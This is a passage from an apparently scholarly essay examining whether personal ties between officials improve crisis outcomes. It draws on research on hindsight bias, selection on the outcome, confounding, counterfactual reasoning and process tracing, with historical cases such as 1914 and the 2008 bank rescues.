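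The dissertation *I knew it all along* reports two studies in which a plausible assumption about what had happened produced about as much hindsight bias as definite knowledge did. This matters for crises whose outcome people still dispute. A retired official who assumes that his call to a friend averted a bank run may reinterpret everything before the call as if he knew the call had worked.

According to Roese and Vohs, whether hindsight is an error depends on what someone uses it for. A county manager who learns during a flood that she has nobody to call at the state dam agency is right to go and meet someone there. She would be wrong to conclude that her predecessor should have known he would need that contact. Advice to build ties now because ties decided past crises mixes the two uses by basing a plan for the future on a judgement about the past.

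The evidence that hindsight bias leads to overconfidence is thin. Roese and Vohs list overconfidence among the bias's consequences, and someone who finds the past unsurprising might expect few surprises ahead. But Silverstein (2025) notes in *Hindsight and Numeric Confidence* that although researchers had long speculated that hindsight raises confidence in later decisions, he knew of no empirical evidence for it when he set out to test it.

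### How an ending changes a relationship

The experiment closest to this subject, reported in *I “Knew” They Wouldn’t Last* (Bleske-Rechek, Gunseor and Nguyen, 2023), used a fictional couple. Sofia and Daniel are students who share hobbies and talk for hours, but they differ over religion and have friends who don't support the relationship. Some participants read that the couple had broken up six months later, some read that they were still together, and some read no ending. Everyone rated where they had expected, or did expect, the couple to be after six months, from 1 (broken up) to 11 (together).

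Among 334 adults at public events and shops, the average was 6.46 with no ending, 4.99 after news of a breakup and 6.86 after news that the couple was still together. The difference between 6.46 and 6.86 was well within chance. The researchers suspected that people assume a couple will stay together unless they hear otherwise, so in a second study they replaced "still together" with an engagement. Among 333 adults online, the average was 4.21 after a breakup, 6.29 with no ending and 7.17 after an engagement. Among 262 students, the engagement made no reliable difference.

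The ending also affected how participants rated the relationship itself. Among the online adults, those told of a breakup rated its quality 3.28 on a seven-point scale, while those given no ending rated it 4.32, although both groups had read the same description. Those told of an engagement rated it 4.76, which was not reliably higher than 4.32 once the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

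Bad news moved people more consistently than good news. If that carries over to officials, the greater danger may be underrating friendships after a failure, rather than overrating them after a success. An interviewer who asks about a botched evacuation would hear that the mayor and the sheriff never got on. Compared with a smooth evacuation run by a pair with an ordinary working relationship, that account would make ties seem to go with success, even if both pairs had got on equally well beforehand. The columnist who contrasted San Francisco in 1989 with New Orleans in 2005 was comparing two relationships whose results were already famous. However, Sofia and Daniel's breakup was the end of their relationship, whereas a flood is an outside event, and nobody seems to have run the experiment with a mayor and a sheriff.

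In *It had to happen*, Klein, Pierucci and colleagues (2010) studied what people remember. They wrote a wartime diary for Paul, a fictional Belgian bartender, with twelve mildly courageous acts, twelve mildly cowardly ones and twelve neutral ones. In one version, an editor's note at the end revealed that Paul had denounced a Jewish family to the Germans. In another, it revealed that he had helped the family escape to England and died under torture. A third version had no ending. A week later, 66 students retold the diary as if to a friend.

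Students who had read the heroic ending recalled an average of 3.83 courageous acts and 1.78 cowardly ones. Those who had read the betrayal recalled 2.96 courageous acts and 2.36 cowardly ones. The ending changed the balance of what people recalled, although the differences within each group were not significant when tested separately. The students only imagined the friend, so the experiment doesn't show how such stories change when people actually pass them on.

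A multiple-choice test suggested how knowing the outcome biases memory. Students who knew the heroic ending were no better at recognizing what had been in the diary, but they were more likely to choose the courageous option whether or not they had read it. Similarly, a retired official might remember a frank talk with a friend before the crisis because such a talk fits the story.

Careful writing doesn't remove hindsight bias. Meuer, Nestler and Oeberst (2022), in *What determines hindsight bias in written work?*, analysed 40 real Wikipedia articles and ran three experiments in which 720 people wrote or edited articles. The articles contained hindsight bias, and its size depended on how strongly an event made people want to make sense of it and how much causal information they had. They found no support for an effect of content policies. They suggest that accounts of disasters, research reports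 and written expert opinions may be especially biased, and these make up much of what anyone can read about how a crisis ended. Earlier work had found the bias mainly in articles on disasters and not in most others, so an official history of a routine event may be fairly free of it.

### The same phone call after success and after failure

Because the rescue of Bear Stearns went through, the call in which Bernanke, Paulson and Geithner settled it now reads as trust between people who didn't need a meeting. If markets had crashed on the Monday anyway, investigators could have presented the same call as a small circle committing public money with nobody there to object. Bleske-Rechek and colleagues expect a similar change in couples, where what looked like constant affection may look like neediness after a breakup.

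Knowing the outcome can make the call seem relevant, just as a British victory made the officers' caution seem relevant. It can also determine whether an observer describes the call as trust or cosiness, and affect which other calls people remember. After a success, they may forget the friend who said no, as the head of Deutsche Bank did to Paulson.

An observer without hindsight bias can still misjudge the officials through *outcome bias*, which means judging a decision by how things turned out instead of by what the person knew when making it. The psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey studied it experimentally in 1988. Suppose an official lends her county's only spare pumps to a friend in the next county because he promises to return them by Friday, and that friends like him keep such promises 80% of the time. Whether she decided well depends on the 80%, on what each county would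 lose without the pumps, and on what else she could have done. But people will say she knew whom to trust if he returns the pumps on time, and that she let a friendship cloud her judgement if he doesn't. Even an observer who remembers that the odds were 80% can make this mistake.

Crises also tend to end very well or very badly, which may lead people to explain them through their leaders. In 1985 James Meindl and colleagues used the term *romance of leadership* for the tendency to credit or blame leaders for results, especially extreme ones. The same tendency could easily extend to a friendship between two leaders, though a Treasury secretary could deserve credit without his friendships deserving any. Klein and colleagues cite research by McClure, Hilton and Sutton that gives another reason to expect this mistake. When people were asked to choose the cause of an event from a chain of causes,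 they preferred the nearest one that somebody had intended. In the invented case of the dam, the mayor's call to the manager fits that description far better than the older operating rule that kept the town dry.

Hindsight may not always inflate the apparent effect of a tie, because it could raise the apparent chance of a good ending both with the tie and without it. Suppose an observer would have said beforehand that a crisis had a 60% chance of ending well with the tie and 50% if the same people had been strangers. Afterwards she puts the chance with the tie at 75%. If she now thinks strangers would have had a 65% chance, because the crisis "had to" end well, she still credits the tie with 10 percentage points. If she leaves the strangers at 50%, she credits it with 25. Fischhoff's students never had to estimate how the war would have gone without one particular fact, so his results don't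 show which of these people do. The changes in relevance suggest that people give some of the credit to whatever fact best fits the ending, and when the people telling the story were friends, that fact is often the friendship.

### Experts and remedies

All of this evidence comes from conditions much simpler than a crisis. Most participants were students or members of the public who spent a few minutes with a short text about strangers. A historian spends years with an archive and will have read the memos that predicted failure. But more material also gives the historian more causes to build a story from, and Meuer and colleagues found that the availability of causal information affects the size of the bias.

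Expertise doesn't seem to make people immune to hindsight bias. Roese and Vohs list evidence of it in medical diagnosis, auditing and managerial choice. One of their examples is a physician who testifies that a colleague should have seen a tumour in an early X-ray because a later one shows it clearly. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham found, however, that familiarity with the task affects the size of the bias. Bleske-Rechek and colleagues noticed that many of the adults they approached joked about being experts on relationships, and they cite work suggesting that people who feel like experts may be more susceptible. Those adults differed from the students in age and much else, so the comparison is only suggestive. A crisis manager with thirty years of experience knows how calls get made, but also knows how those crises ended, which could bias their judgment of the calls.

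Fischhoff's evidence suggests that telling people to ignore what they know is mostly a poor remedy for hindsight bias. Roese and Vohs report that having people consider other causal explanations for the same outcome can help. *Hindsight Bias in Forensic Mental Health Novices and Experts* (Weber, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) also describes strategies against bias as effective in various areas.

For personal ties, the remedy would be to ask an interviewee to explain the same success without mentioning the friendship. Frank Jordan, the San Francisco police chief, could have answered that his department and the federal agencies had planned together for an earthquake. A second exercise is to describe how the same friendship could have led to failure, perhaps because neither friend wanted to tell the other that his plan was bad. Neither exercise shows which explanation is right, and a fluent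 person can invent a rival explanation for nearly anything. But an interviewee's failure to think of even one may result more from how often he has told the story than from what happened in the crisis.

Researchers can also hide a crisis's outcome from the people who judge it. They could give readers the call logs and memos up to the moment of decision and ask how close the officials seem and how likely the plan is to work. Fischhoff chose obscure events for this reason, so that his students wouldn't know what had happened. The method would suit a county flood from the 1980s, but it would be hard to find qualified readers who don't know how the Cuban missile crisis ended. For crises that famous, the judgement about the ties has to come from records that people made before the crisis ended.

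## Studying only successes, and comparing unlike crises

Even if every account of a crisis were accurate and free of hindsight bias, the accounts could still mislead when read together, because people tend to write about the crises that ended well. A complete list of crises would remove that bias, but officials who are friends would still tend to differ from officials who are strangers in skill, seniority and much else, and those differences also affect how a crisis ends.

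### Half of the information

*Selection on the outcome* means choosing cases to study because they ended in a certain way. The political scientist Barbara Geddes explained the problem in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (1990). Suppose a researcher wants to know why countries A and B grew faster than countries C to G. If she studies only A and B, she can find out what they have in common, but she also needs to know whether C to G lack it.

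Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico all grew very fast while their governments kept tight control of workers, and many scholars concluded that this control helped them grow. To test this theory, Geddes scored developing countries from 1, where workers could organize and strike freely, to 4, where unions were illegal or wholly under government control, or violence against workers was severe. She compared the scores with growth in income per head between 1960 and 1982. In a sample that included slow-growing countries, the scores explained only 7% of the variation in growth, and countries with more repression grew slightly more slowly, if anything. Geddes didn't claim to have disproved the theory, since a simple comparison of two variables can miss a real effect, but the five success stories had offered no evidence for it.

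Someone who studies five well-managed crises and finds old friends at the centre of each is in the same position. She has learned something about how friends work together, and Geddes agrees that studying successes helps show how things happen and which causes are plausible. But she can't tell from these cases whether old friends were also at the centre of the crises that went badly.

Researchers can select on the outcome without meaning to. Specialists on East Asia chose their countries by region, but East Asian countries grew by an average of 5.2% a year in this period and African countries by 1.0%, so choosing the region amounted to choosing fast growth. Something similar can happen when panel organizers invite respected senior practitioners to talk about relationships. Even if the organizers don't consider how anyone's crises ended, an emergency manager whose crises all ended badly is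 unlikely to have the reputation and seniority to be invited.

### Why the failures go missing

Jerker Denrell, who studies organizations, made a related argument about business in *Vicarious Learning, Under-Sampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (2003). Managers learn from the firms they can see, which are the ones that survived. Firms with bad strategies close or change course, and organizations promote managers with good results and remove the rest, so information about failure gets scarcer over time. In a Stanford article on his work, Krakovsky (2004) reports Denrell's example of a useless finding, that all successful executives brush their teeth.

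Denrell also argued that leaving out failures makes risky practices look good. He once heard a speaker describe people who had founded several companies as unusually persistent and good at winning over sceptics, and it struck him that someone would need the same qualities to fail spectacularly. Close ties between officials could also make both very good and very bad outcomes more likely. Suppose strangers score 5 out of 10 in every crisis. Friends commit faster and raise fewer objections, so they score 9 when their first idea is right, which is half the time, and 1 when it is wrong. Both groups average 5. If writers ignore every crisis that scored below 4, the friends in their books average 9 and the strangers still average 5.

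Ties can look helpful even without that difference in risk. In a hypothetical set of 100 crises, 60 involve personal ties among the people in charge and 40 do not. Half of each group end well, so ties have no effect. Writers then cover 80% of the good endings with ties, 30% of the good endings without them, and 10% of all bad endings.

| | Crises | Ended well | Ended badly | Accounts of good endings | Accounts of bad endings | Success rate in the accounts |
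|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With ties | 60 | 30 | 30 | 24 | 3 | 89% |
| Without ties | 40 | 20 | 20 | 6 | 2 | 75% |

A careful reader who found all 35 accounts and counted both failures and successes would still conclude that personal ties raise the chance of a good outcome by 14 percentage points.

This gap appears because good endings among friends are more likely to be written about than good endings among strangers. That seems plausible, given who gets to publish a memoir and which stories appeal to readers. The shortage of failures alone wouldn't produce the gap. If writers covered 55% of good endings and 10% of bad ones, whether or not the officials were friends, both groups would appear to succeed 85% of the time. That rate would be far too high, but it would be the same for both groups. Readers could correct for the three coverage rates if they knew them, but nobody knows them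 for real crises.

### How selection can hide a real effect

Choosing cases by outcome can also make ties look less important than they are. Collier and Mahoney (1996), in *Insights and Pitfalls*, plotted illustrative data in which the outcome rose by 0.77 points for each one-point increase in the cause. When they kept only cases with outcomes of at least 120 on a scale that ran to 200, the slope fell to 0.18. A case with little of the cause can have a high outcome only if something else raises it, so the cause seems to matter much less among these cases.

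Suppose a researcher studies only crises that ended well, comparing the fairly good outcomes with the very good ones. If ties help, the strangers in her sample probably had some other advantage, such as a milder flood or a better plan, or their crises wouldn't have ended well enough to be included. She will wrongly conclude that ties made little difference.

Collier and Mahoney used this point against part of Geddes's argument. Geddes had found that more control of labour went with faster growth among seven East Asian countries, but that the link vanished in her wider sample. Choosing fast-growing countries should normally weaken such a link, so Collier and Mahoney doubted that selection had produced it. The wider sample may instead have included countries where the cause worked differently. Similarly, a study that pools county floods with nuclear standoffs could show no average effect of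 ties even if they matter a good deal in floods.

Their article also covers a dispute about *deterrence*, the use of threats to stop an attack before it starts. The political scientists Christopher Achen and Duncan Snidal complained that case studies of deterrence covered almost entirely crises, and by the time there is a crisis, deterrence has already failed in some sense. Studies of personal ties may have the same problem. If two ministers who are friends settle a dispute over the phone before anybody calls it a crisis, it won't appear in any list of crises, so these lists leave out some of the best results that ties could produce. Nobody knows how many such disputes there are, but they are a reason not to assume that every selection effect exaggerates the value of ties.

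### Cousins who went to war

One remedy is to look for *negative cases*, crises that ended badly despite strong ties or well without them. July 1914 is a famous example of the first kind. *The Willy-Nicky Telegrams* (Lupşor) describes Wilhelm II of Germany and Nicholas II of Russia as third cousins by descent and first cousins through Nicholas's wife. They called each other Willy and Nicky. Lupşor says that they seldom wrote, but Levine (1920) reports that a case of Nicholas's private papers held seventy-three letters from Wilhelm, which suggests a fairly long relationship.

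Austria-Hungary, Germany's ally, declared war on Serbia on 28 July, and Russia supported Serbia. Between 29 July and 1 August the cousins exchanged telegrams in English. Nicholas warned that pressure would soon force him to take measures that would lead to war. *WI Willy Nicky Telegrams Stop the Great War*, a thread on an alternate-history forum, includes a passage in which he begged Wilhelm "in the name of our old friendship" to stop his allies from going too far. *The Willy-Nicky Telegrams*, an encyclopedia's account, notes that Wilhelm tried to persuade Austria-Hungary to draw back while preparing his army to fight on two fronts. Nicholas ordered his army to mobilize, withdrew the order, then issued it again. Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August.

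The early steps of the usual mechanism were all present. The two men had a tie, used it, and wrote to each other more quickly and frankly than strangers probably would have. But the contact didn't produce cooperation between their governments. Each man was unwilling to abandon an ally, and once armies had mobilized, it was hard for any political leader to call them back.

The friendship between Wilhelm and Nicholas may have delayed Russia's full mobilization by about a day if, as many historians believe, one of Wilhelm's telegrams persuaded Nicholas to withdraw his first order. That delay did not prevent war in 1914, but a similar one might in another crisis. Kinship alone doesn't count as a personal tie here, because anyone who inherited either throne would also have been some sort of cousin to the other ruler.

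The 1914 telegrams show that close ties don't guarantee a good ending. They are much weaker evidence on whether ties help. Suppose ties raise the chance of a good ending from 50% to 60%. Then 40% of crises with ties should still end badly, compared with 50% if ties do nothing. One bad ending has a likelihood ratio of 0.4 / 0.5, or 0.8, and should move someone who was 50% confident that ties help this much to about 44%. The shift should be smaller for 1914 because people remember the telegrams because war followed, so anyone who offers them as a counterexample has also selected on the outcome.

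### The same officials and three firms

The financial crisis of 2008 allows a closer comparison because largely the same people dealt with three failing firms. In March the Federal Reserve lent money to support JPMorgan Chase's purchase of Bear Stearns. Lehman Brothers went bankrupt on 15 September. The next day the Federal Reserve agreed to lend up to $85 billion to the insurer AIG. Bernanke, Paulson and Geithner were at the centre of all three decisions and trusted each other about as much each time, so their ties can't explain why Lehman went bankrupt and the other two firms didn't.

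The three cases also differed in other ways. Bear Stearns had a buyer, while Lehman lost its last one. The officials say Lehman also lacked collateral, which Ball disputes. When they decided about AIG, they had already seen how markets reacted to Lehman's failure.

The comparison's lesson about ties depends on why the officials didn't rescue Lehman. If the law prevented a rescue, the failure shows that trust among the rescuers can't remove a legal limit. If Paulson chose to let the bank fail, the three officials may have worked well together to carry out a bad decision. Either way, no one can tell whether strangers would have done worse with all three firms. Perhaps the AIG loan took a day instead of a week because the officials knew each other. Also, only the relationships among the three officials stayed constant. Each official knew some of the firms' heads better than others, and those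 ties might explain some of the difference in outcomes.

It is also unclear whether the events of 2008 count as one crisis or several. A writer could have called Bear Stearns a success for personal trust that summer, then called the whole year a failure if the account ended on 15 September. Geddes describes a similar problem in the economist Albert Hirschman's study of Chile. Hirschman's figures ended in 1961, after inflation had fallen from 33% in 1959 to 5% in 1960 and 10% in 1961, and he argued that competing groups would in time learn that pushing up prices was futile. The figures up to 1972 show no sign that they did. His study ended at an unusual moment, perhaps only because 1961 was the last year with data. Ending an account of a crisis when officials reach an agreement creates the same problem.

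### What counterexamples can refute

Theda Skocpol argued from the revolutions in France, Russia and China that foreign military pressure contributes to revolutions. Geddes checked this against Latin American countries that she thought had the right social structure. In seven instances, a country lost a war and was invaded or lost territory, but had no revolution within twenty years. Mexico in 1910 and Nicaragua in 1979 had revolutions without a recent defeat. Only Bolivia, defeated in 1935, fitted the argument, with a revolution in 1952. Geddes concluded that these counterexamples cast doubt on Skocpol's argument.

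Jasjeet Sekhon did a different calculation with the same cases in *Quality Meets Quantity* (2004). A revolution followed one defeat in eight. To find how often revolutions happened without a defeat, he divided the remaining years into twenty-year blocks, and even on his most cautious count the rate was about one in 18. So the cases that seemed to refute Skocpol's claim fit it quite well if it means that defeat makes revolution more likely. But Sekhon's comparison depends entirely on Bolivia, and he didn't claim that the difference was statistically significant. Collier and Mahoney point out that Skocpol had said her argument didn't cover countries with a colonial past, so the test may have been irrelevant.

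A long list of friends who succeeded, or of friends who failed, isn't enough to show whether friendship helps. Showing that personal ties change the probability of a good outcome requires counts of the crises that ended well and those that ended badly, both with ties and without them. The number of crises that strangers resolved well is probably the hardest to find, because participants have little reason to mention that they had never met.

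### Are ties necessary?

Someone who believes in personal ties might claim only that they are *necessary*, meaning that no crisis ends well without them, and not that they are sufficient. Studying only successes is the right way to test that claim.

Dion (2011), in *Evidência e Inferência em Estudos Comparados*, a Portuguese translation of an article first published in 1998, defends this method. If a state crisis is necessary for a revolution, every revolution must follow one, so researchers can test the claim by looking for a revolution that didn't. State crises that led to no revolution are irrelevant to this test, because a necessary condition need not produce the outcome. Dion points out that some of the scholars Geddes criticized had called weak unions a prerequisite for growth, so their choice of fast-growing countries may have been sound.

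He also showed that the test can work with few cases. Suppose a researcher starts with a 50% probability that ties are necessary for success, and assumes that if they aren't, half of all successes would still involve them. Each success with ties then doubles the odds that they are necessary, so five in a row raise the probability to 97%.

That result depends heavily on how common ties would be if they weren't necessary. If 60% of successes would involve ties anyway, Dion's calculation requires six cases for 95% confidence. If 90% would, it requires nearly 30. The 90% figure may be closer to the truth for senior officials, who have usually worked in the same few institutions for decades and nearly always know somebody else in the room. Testing the weaker claim that 95% of successes involve ties takes 52 cases when the alternative is 90%.

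Biased accounts make this worse. In the invented record above, 24 of the 30 published successes had ties, although strangers achieved 40% of all the successes. A researcher who picked five of the 30 at random would find ties in all five about 30% of the time. If she assumed that half of successes would have ties even if ties weren't necessary, she would then be 97% confident in the false conclusion that they were. Dion warns against the closely related mistake of choosing successes in a way that depends on the supposed condition. Anyone who collects cases by asking officials for stories about relationships makes this mistake.

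The definition of a tie also has to stay the same across cases. Robert Kennedy and Anatoly Dobrynin knew each other before October 1962 but weren't friends. If any previous acquaintance counts as a tie, the missile crisis is another success with one. If only friendship counts, it is a success without a tie, and a single clear case of that kind refutes the claim that friendship is necessary. A researcher who chooses the definition after looking at the cases can keep choosing whichever one protects the claim.

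A condition that holds in every success may not help explain success. Dion gives the examples of oxygen, which is necessary for a presidential election but explains nothing about one, and school graduations, which come before every presidential election without being needed for it. Ties could be like the graduations if every successful team had experienced members and experienced people always know each other. Ties would then be present in every success without being needed, and the advice to build relationships would be wrong.

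### Skilled people have more friends

Sekhon gave a reason to doubt his own comparison of defeats and revolutions. Weak states may be more likely to have revolutions, and other countries may also be more likely to attack them. Defeated countries would then have more revolutions even if defeat caused none. State weakness would be a *confounder*, something that makes both the supposed cause and the outcome more likely.

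Skill is an obvious confounder for ties. Able officials get invited to more meetings, stay longer in public life and attract other able people. Suppose 200 teams each face one crisis, and the records are complete. Of the 100 skilled teams, 80% have ties and 70% succeed. Of the 100 unskilled teams, 30% have ties and 30% succeed. Within each group, teams with and without ties succeed at the same rate.

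| | Teams with ties | Of these, succeeded | Teams without ties | Of these, succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 80 | 56 (70%) | 20 | 14 (70%) |
| Unskilled | 30 | 9 (30%) | 70 | 21 (30%) |
| All | 110 | 65 (59%) | 90 | 35 (39%) |

In this example, teams with ties succeed 59% of the time and teams without them 39%, although ties have no effect. The gap appears even with accurate memories and every failure counted, because most teams with ties are skilled and most teams without them aren't.

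One remedy, based on the first two rows of the table, is to compare skilled teams only with skilled teams and unskilled teams only with unskilled ones. This works if the researcher can tell which teams are skilled. Suppose she classifies each team correctly 80% of the time. Among the teams she calls skilled, those with ties succeed 67% of the time and those without succeed 51% of the time. Among the teams she calls unskilled, the figures are 46% and 33%. Most of the false 20-point gap remains, even though she adjusted for the right thing and usually measured it correctly.

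The researcher also has to judge each team's skill before she knows how the crisis ended, or outcome bias will lead her to call the successful teams skilled and the others unskilled. In the extreme case, every team she calls skilled will have succeeded and every other team will have failed, so comparing friends with strangers at the same skill level will show no difference even when ties have a large effect.

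### Other reasons friends succeed

Seniority is a confounder much like skill, since an official like Fauci gains friends and expertise together. Shared interests differ because they belong to organizations rather than individual officials. Officials from two navies that want the same sea lanes open will meet often, get on well and cooperate when something goes wrong. Their friendship may add little to what the two governments already wanted. July 1914 helps separate the two influences because interests and friendship favored different outcomes, and the outcome followed the interests.

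People also make friends with those they expect to cooperate with. A police chief is more likely to have lunch with the head of the local FBI office if that office has been helpful than if it has refused his requests. Collier and Mahoney describe the same difficulty in research on racially integrated schools. Parents could choose to send their children to one, so pupils at integrated schools might have performed differently from other pupils for reasons unrelated to integration.

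A past outcome can also create the tie. Collier and Mahoney cite an argument by Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi that economic growth may affect whether a country is a democracy, as well as the reverse. Similarly, two agencies that handled the last flood well together probably formed more friendships than two that blamed each other. The first pair will probably also do better in the next flood, but their friendships may only reflect whatever made the agencies work well together the first time.

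Confounding can also make ties look useless or harmful. Presidents may send people who know and trust each other to the worst crises, and emergency managers who live beside dangerous rivers have more reason to get to know their neighbours. Suppose ties add ten percentage points in every crisis, so that friends succeed in 40% of hard crises and 90% of easy ones, and strangers in 30% and 80%. If 80% of friends' crises are hard but only 20% of strangers' are, friends will succeed 50% of the time and strangers 70%. Comparing these overall rates would suggest that friendship lowers the success rate by 20 points, when it actually raises it by ten.

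Real records probably combine confounding with selective reporting. If writers covered the 200 teams at the rates used earlier, 80% of successes with ties, 30% of successes without them and 10% of failures, teams with ties would seem to succeed 92% of the time and the others 66%. The false gap would grow from 20 points to 26. It would still be 26 points if a thousand teams were reported in the same way, and the larger sample would make readers more confident in it.

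## Testing the claim inside a single crisis

A researcher can study one crisis closely instead of adding up many with unreliable records, but it isn't obvious how one crisis could show what caused its outcome. *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science* (Fearon, 1991) explains the problem in terms of *degrees of freedom*, the number of cases minus the number of proposed causes minus one. One crisis and one friendship give 1 − 1 − 1, or minus one, which is too few to support a causal claim. The researcher has to add cases, and Fearon argued that there are only two ways to do so. She can compare the crisis with other real ones, which brings back selection and confounding, or she can imagine the same crisis without the friendship and argue about how it would have ended.

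Anyone who says that a friendship saved the day has already chosen to imagine the crisis without it, usually without describing what they imagined.

### Rules for a usable counterfactual

To build a usable counterfactual, a researcher changes one thing, keeps the rest of history as it was, and states the principle that links the change to the new outcome. That principle needs support from outside the crisis. Without that support, a researcher who argues that "friends cooperate better, so strangers would have cooperated worse" is assuming the claim they set out to test.

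One of Fearon's examples is the 1964 military coup in Brazil. The political scientist Alfred Stepan argued that President João Goulart helped to bring it about. Twelve days after Goulart proposed major economic and constitutional reforms, his opponents still had no coalition strong enough to overthrow him. Then sailors and junior officers mutinied, Goulart treated them leniently, and senior officers rallied behind a coup. Stepan pointed to the divisions in the army before the mutiny and relied on the principle that plotters don't act until they expect enough support. Together these imply that a sterner Goulart might have survived. Fearon thought Stepan should have taken the imagined history further, because perhaps no civilian could have governed Brazil for long. Stories that credit personal ties often have the same gap, since a call to a friend that seems to save a bank may only delay its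 failure by a few days.

Keeping the rest of history fixed is hard. Stephen Van Evera blamed the First World War partly on a "cult of the offensive", the belief among European leaders that whoever attacked first had a great advantage. Without it, he argued, they would have mobilized more slowly and the crisis of 1914 would probably have stayed small. Scott Sagan replied that purely defensive armies could not have protected their countries' allies, which might have caused other wars. The dispute is about what Fearon, following the philosopher Nelson Goodman, called *cotenability*, the requirement that the imagined change be compatible with the other facts the argument relies on.

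Fearon used this rule to answer the objection that some things could not have been otherwise. We can ask what two senior officials' acquaintance contributed to a crisis even if they may have been bound to know each other after decades in the same institutions. A critic who objects has to show that if they had been strangers, something else that affected the crisis would have changed too.

Fearon expected small causes, such as a single decision, to pass this test more easily than large ones like nationalism, because removing them requires fewer other changes. Removing a friendship between two officials is a larger change than it appears if the friendship is also the reason one of them got the job, because a different person would then hold the post.

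A sound counterfactual can also point to a cause that nobody can learn from. Pascal remarked that if Cleopatra's nose had been shorter, history might have been different, but her nose hardly counts as a cause of the First World War. Fearon suggests that a cause should make the outcome more likely, not merely come before it in a long series of accidents. Suppose two officials stay late at a friend's birthday dinner, miss a plane that crashes, and go on to manage a bank panic well. The panic would have gone worse without the friendship, but the friendship helped only by making them miss the plane, so the case gives no reason to make friends with officials.

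Scholars disagree about how strict such rules should be. Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin set out six criteria for judging counterfactual arguments in 1996, and *Squeezing Water out of Stones. On Historical Counterfactuals* (2020) comments on them. The review *What's So Different about a Counterfactual?* (2000) calls many of the criteria that social scientists had proposed unrealistic and too restrictive, and offers eight of its own. It also argues that factual and counterfactual claims differ only in degree, because both depend on assumptions, a chain of logic and consistency with the evidence. The political scientist Jack Levy describes a more practical problem, which is that leaders defend their policies by describing the disasters that other choices would have brought. An official does the same when he says that the banks would have collapsed without his friends.

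### A competent stranger in the same post

The test for a personal tie is to ask what would have happened with a competent stranger in the same post. Strictly, measuring the tie's effect means comparing the same two people as friends and as strangers, but nobody can observe the same official without the friendship. Because posts change hands, the closest available comparison is a newcomer of similar ability. The stranger must have the same authority, instructions and information, or the comparison will also measure the effects of those differences.

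Robert Kennedy's visit to Dobrynin shows how difficult this is. The president chose his brother to go, and if a stranger had been attorney general, the president would probably have sent somebody else, perhaps Dean Rusk. The sensible comparison is therefore between Robert Kennedy and Rusk carrying the same offer.

According to Fearon, judging which cause mattered more requires imagining at least two alternative versions of a crisis. To argue that Robert Kennedy's relationships mattered more than the concession over Turkey, a historian would have to imagine Kennedy arriving without the concession and a stranger arriving with it, then show that Kennedy would have done better. Since Khrushchev had asked for the concession, the stranger seems more likely to have succeeded.

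### Hoop tests and smoking guns

An argument about how a crisis might have gone differently still needs evidence from the actual crisis. *Process tracing* means testing a causal claim inside one case by checking whether each step it predicts left evidence. Collier complained in *Understanding Process Tracing* that scholars often invoke the method without understanding it well or applying it rigorously. Its best-known tests come from Van Evera.

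A *hoop test* looks for evidence that should almost certainly exist if the claim is true. Failing the test seriously weakens the claim, but passing it proves little, because the same evidence might well exist if the claim were false. A *smoking-gun test* looks for evidence that would be hard to explain if the claim were false. Finding it strongly supports the claim, but failing to find it weakens the claim only slightly, because such evidence is often missing even when the claim is true.

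Suppose a researcher begins with a 50% belief that ties mattered in a crisis. The probabilities below are invented.

| Test | Chance of the evidence if ties mattered | Chance if they didn't | Belief if she finds it | Belief if it is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoop | 95% | 50% | 66% | 9% |
| Smoking gun | 30% | 3% | 91% | 42% |

In the hoop test, the probability that ties mattered and the evidence turns up is 0.5 × 0.95, or 0.475. The probability that ties didn't matter and the evidence turns up is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. If she finds the evidence, her belief that ties mattered rises to 0.475 / 0.725, or about 66%. If the evidence is missing, the two probabilities are 0.025 and 0.25, and her belief falls to about 9%.

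In the invented story of the mayor and the dam manager, the claim that their tie mattered fails a hoop test, because the crew had started closing the gates before the mayor called. The invented log of a request refused to a stranger and then granted to a friend would be a smoking gun for the claim that a tie mattered.

Two other kinds of test are less useful here. A *straw in the wind*, such as two friends crediting their friendship, barely changes the odds. A *doubly decisive* test would settle the matter either way, but crises seldom leave evidence that good. If the evidence had a 95% chance of appearing when ties mattered and a 5% chance when they didn't, a researcher who started at 50% would end at 95% if she found it and 5% if she didn't. Four independent pieces of evidence, each twice as likely if ties mattered, would raise her estimate almost as far, to 94%.

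The best evidence for a personal tie would be a record made at the time of a decision that someone reversed after a contact that no formal channel could have supplied. Each part of that description removes a rival explanation:

- A record made at the time can't have absorbed the author's knowledge of the ending.
- A reversal shows that the decision had been going the other way, which the dam manager's promise to the mayor doesn't.
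- A contact that no formal channel could have supplied separates the friendship from the two offices. If the official's duties required her to take the call, a stranger in her friend's post would have got through too.

Dobrynin's cable about Robert Kennedy's mood has the first and last of these features, but it records no reversal.

Weaker evidence would include minutes in which an official vouches for someone he knows, or a form that went unanswered while a friend's identical request was approved. A friendship could also have prevented a bad decision, in which case there may be no reversal to find.

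Missing evidence counts only if the researcher would have expected to find it. *Process tracing briefing*, from TASO, a British centre for research on higher education, borrows Andrew Bennett and Jeffrey Checkel's example of someone who feels in his pocket for change, finds none, and so has good evidence that there is none. A gap in an archive is weaker evidence, because officials settle some things by phone, as they did with Bear Stearns.

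### Peru, 1969

A dispute between the United States and Peru allows a test close to that of the competent stranger, because the American ambassador was about to leave while the issues stayed much the same. In *Conflict, Cooperation, and Delegated Diplomacy*, Malis (2021) argued that a change of ambassador makes armed disputes more likely, and tested this with statistics and case studies. According to the article's *Supplemental Appendix*, he looked for cases in which a change of ambassador coincided with a dispute and could be compared with a quieter period under nearly the same circumstances. For variety, he chose a dispute with Canada during a long vacancy, one with Egypt (then the United Arab Republic) just after a new ambassador arrived, and the one with Peru just before an ambassador left. All three had plentiful records.

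Malis therefore chose Peru because it had both the supposed cause and the supposed effect. That suits his purpose of showing how a change of ambassador can lead to a dispute, but their coincidence in 1969 is not evidence that one caused the other. The evidence has to come from the steps between them, and each step could be credited to the man, the office or the politics.

John Wesley Jones became U.S. ambassador to Peru in 1963. Peru claimed the sea for 200 miles from its coast, and the United States recognized only three. American law restricted aid to countries that confiscated American fishing boats, so a dispute over tuna could have damaged the wider relationship. Jones's deputy, Ernest Siracusa, later recalled that Jones had "succeeded early on" in negotiating an informal arrangement. The Peruvians mostly ignored the boats, and when they did detain one, someone from the embassy visited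 the port and found a "solution" without violence.

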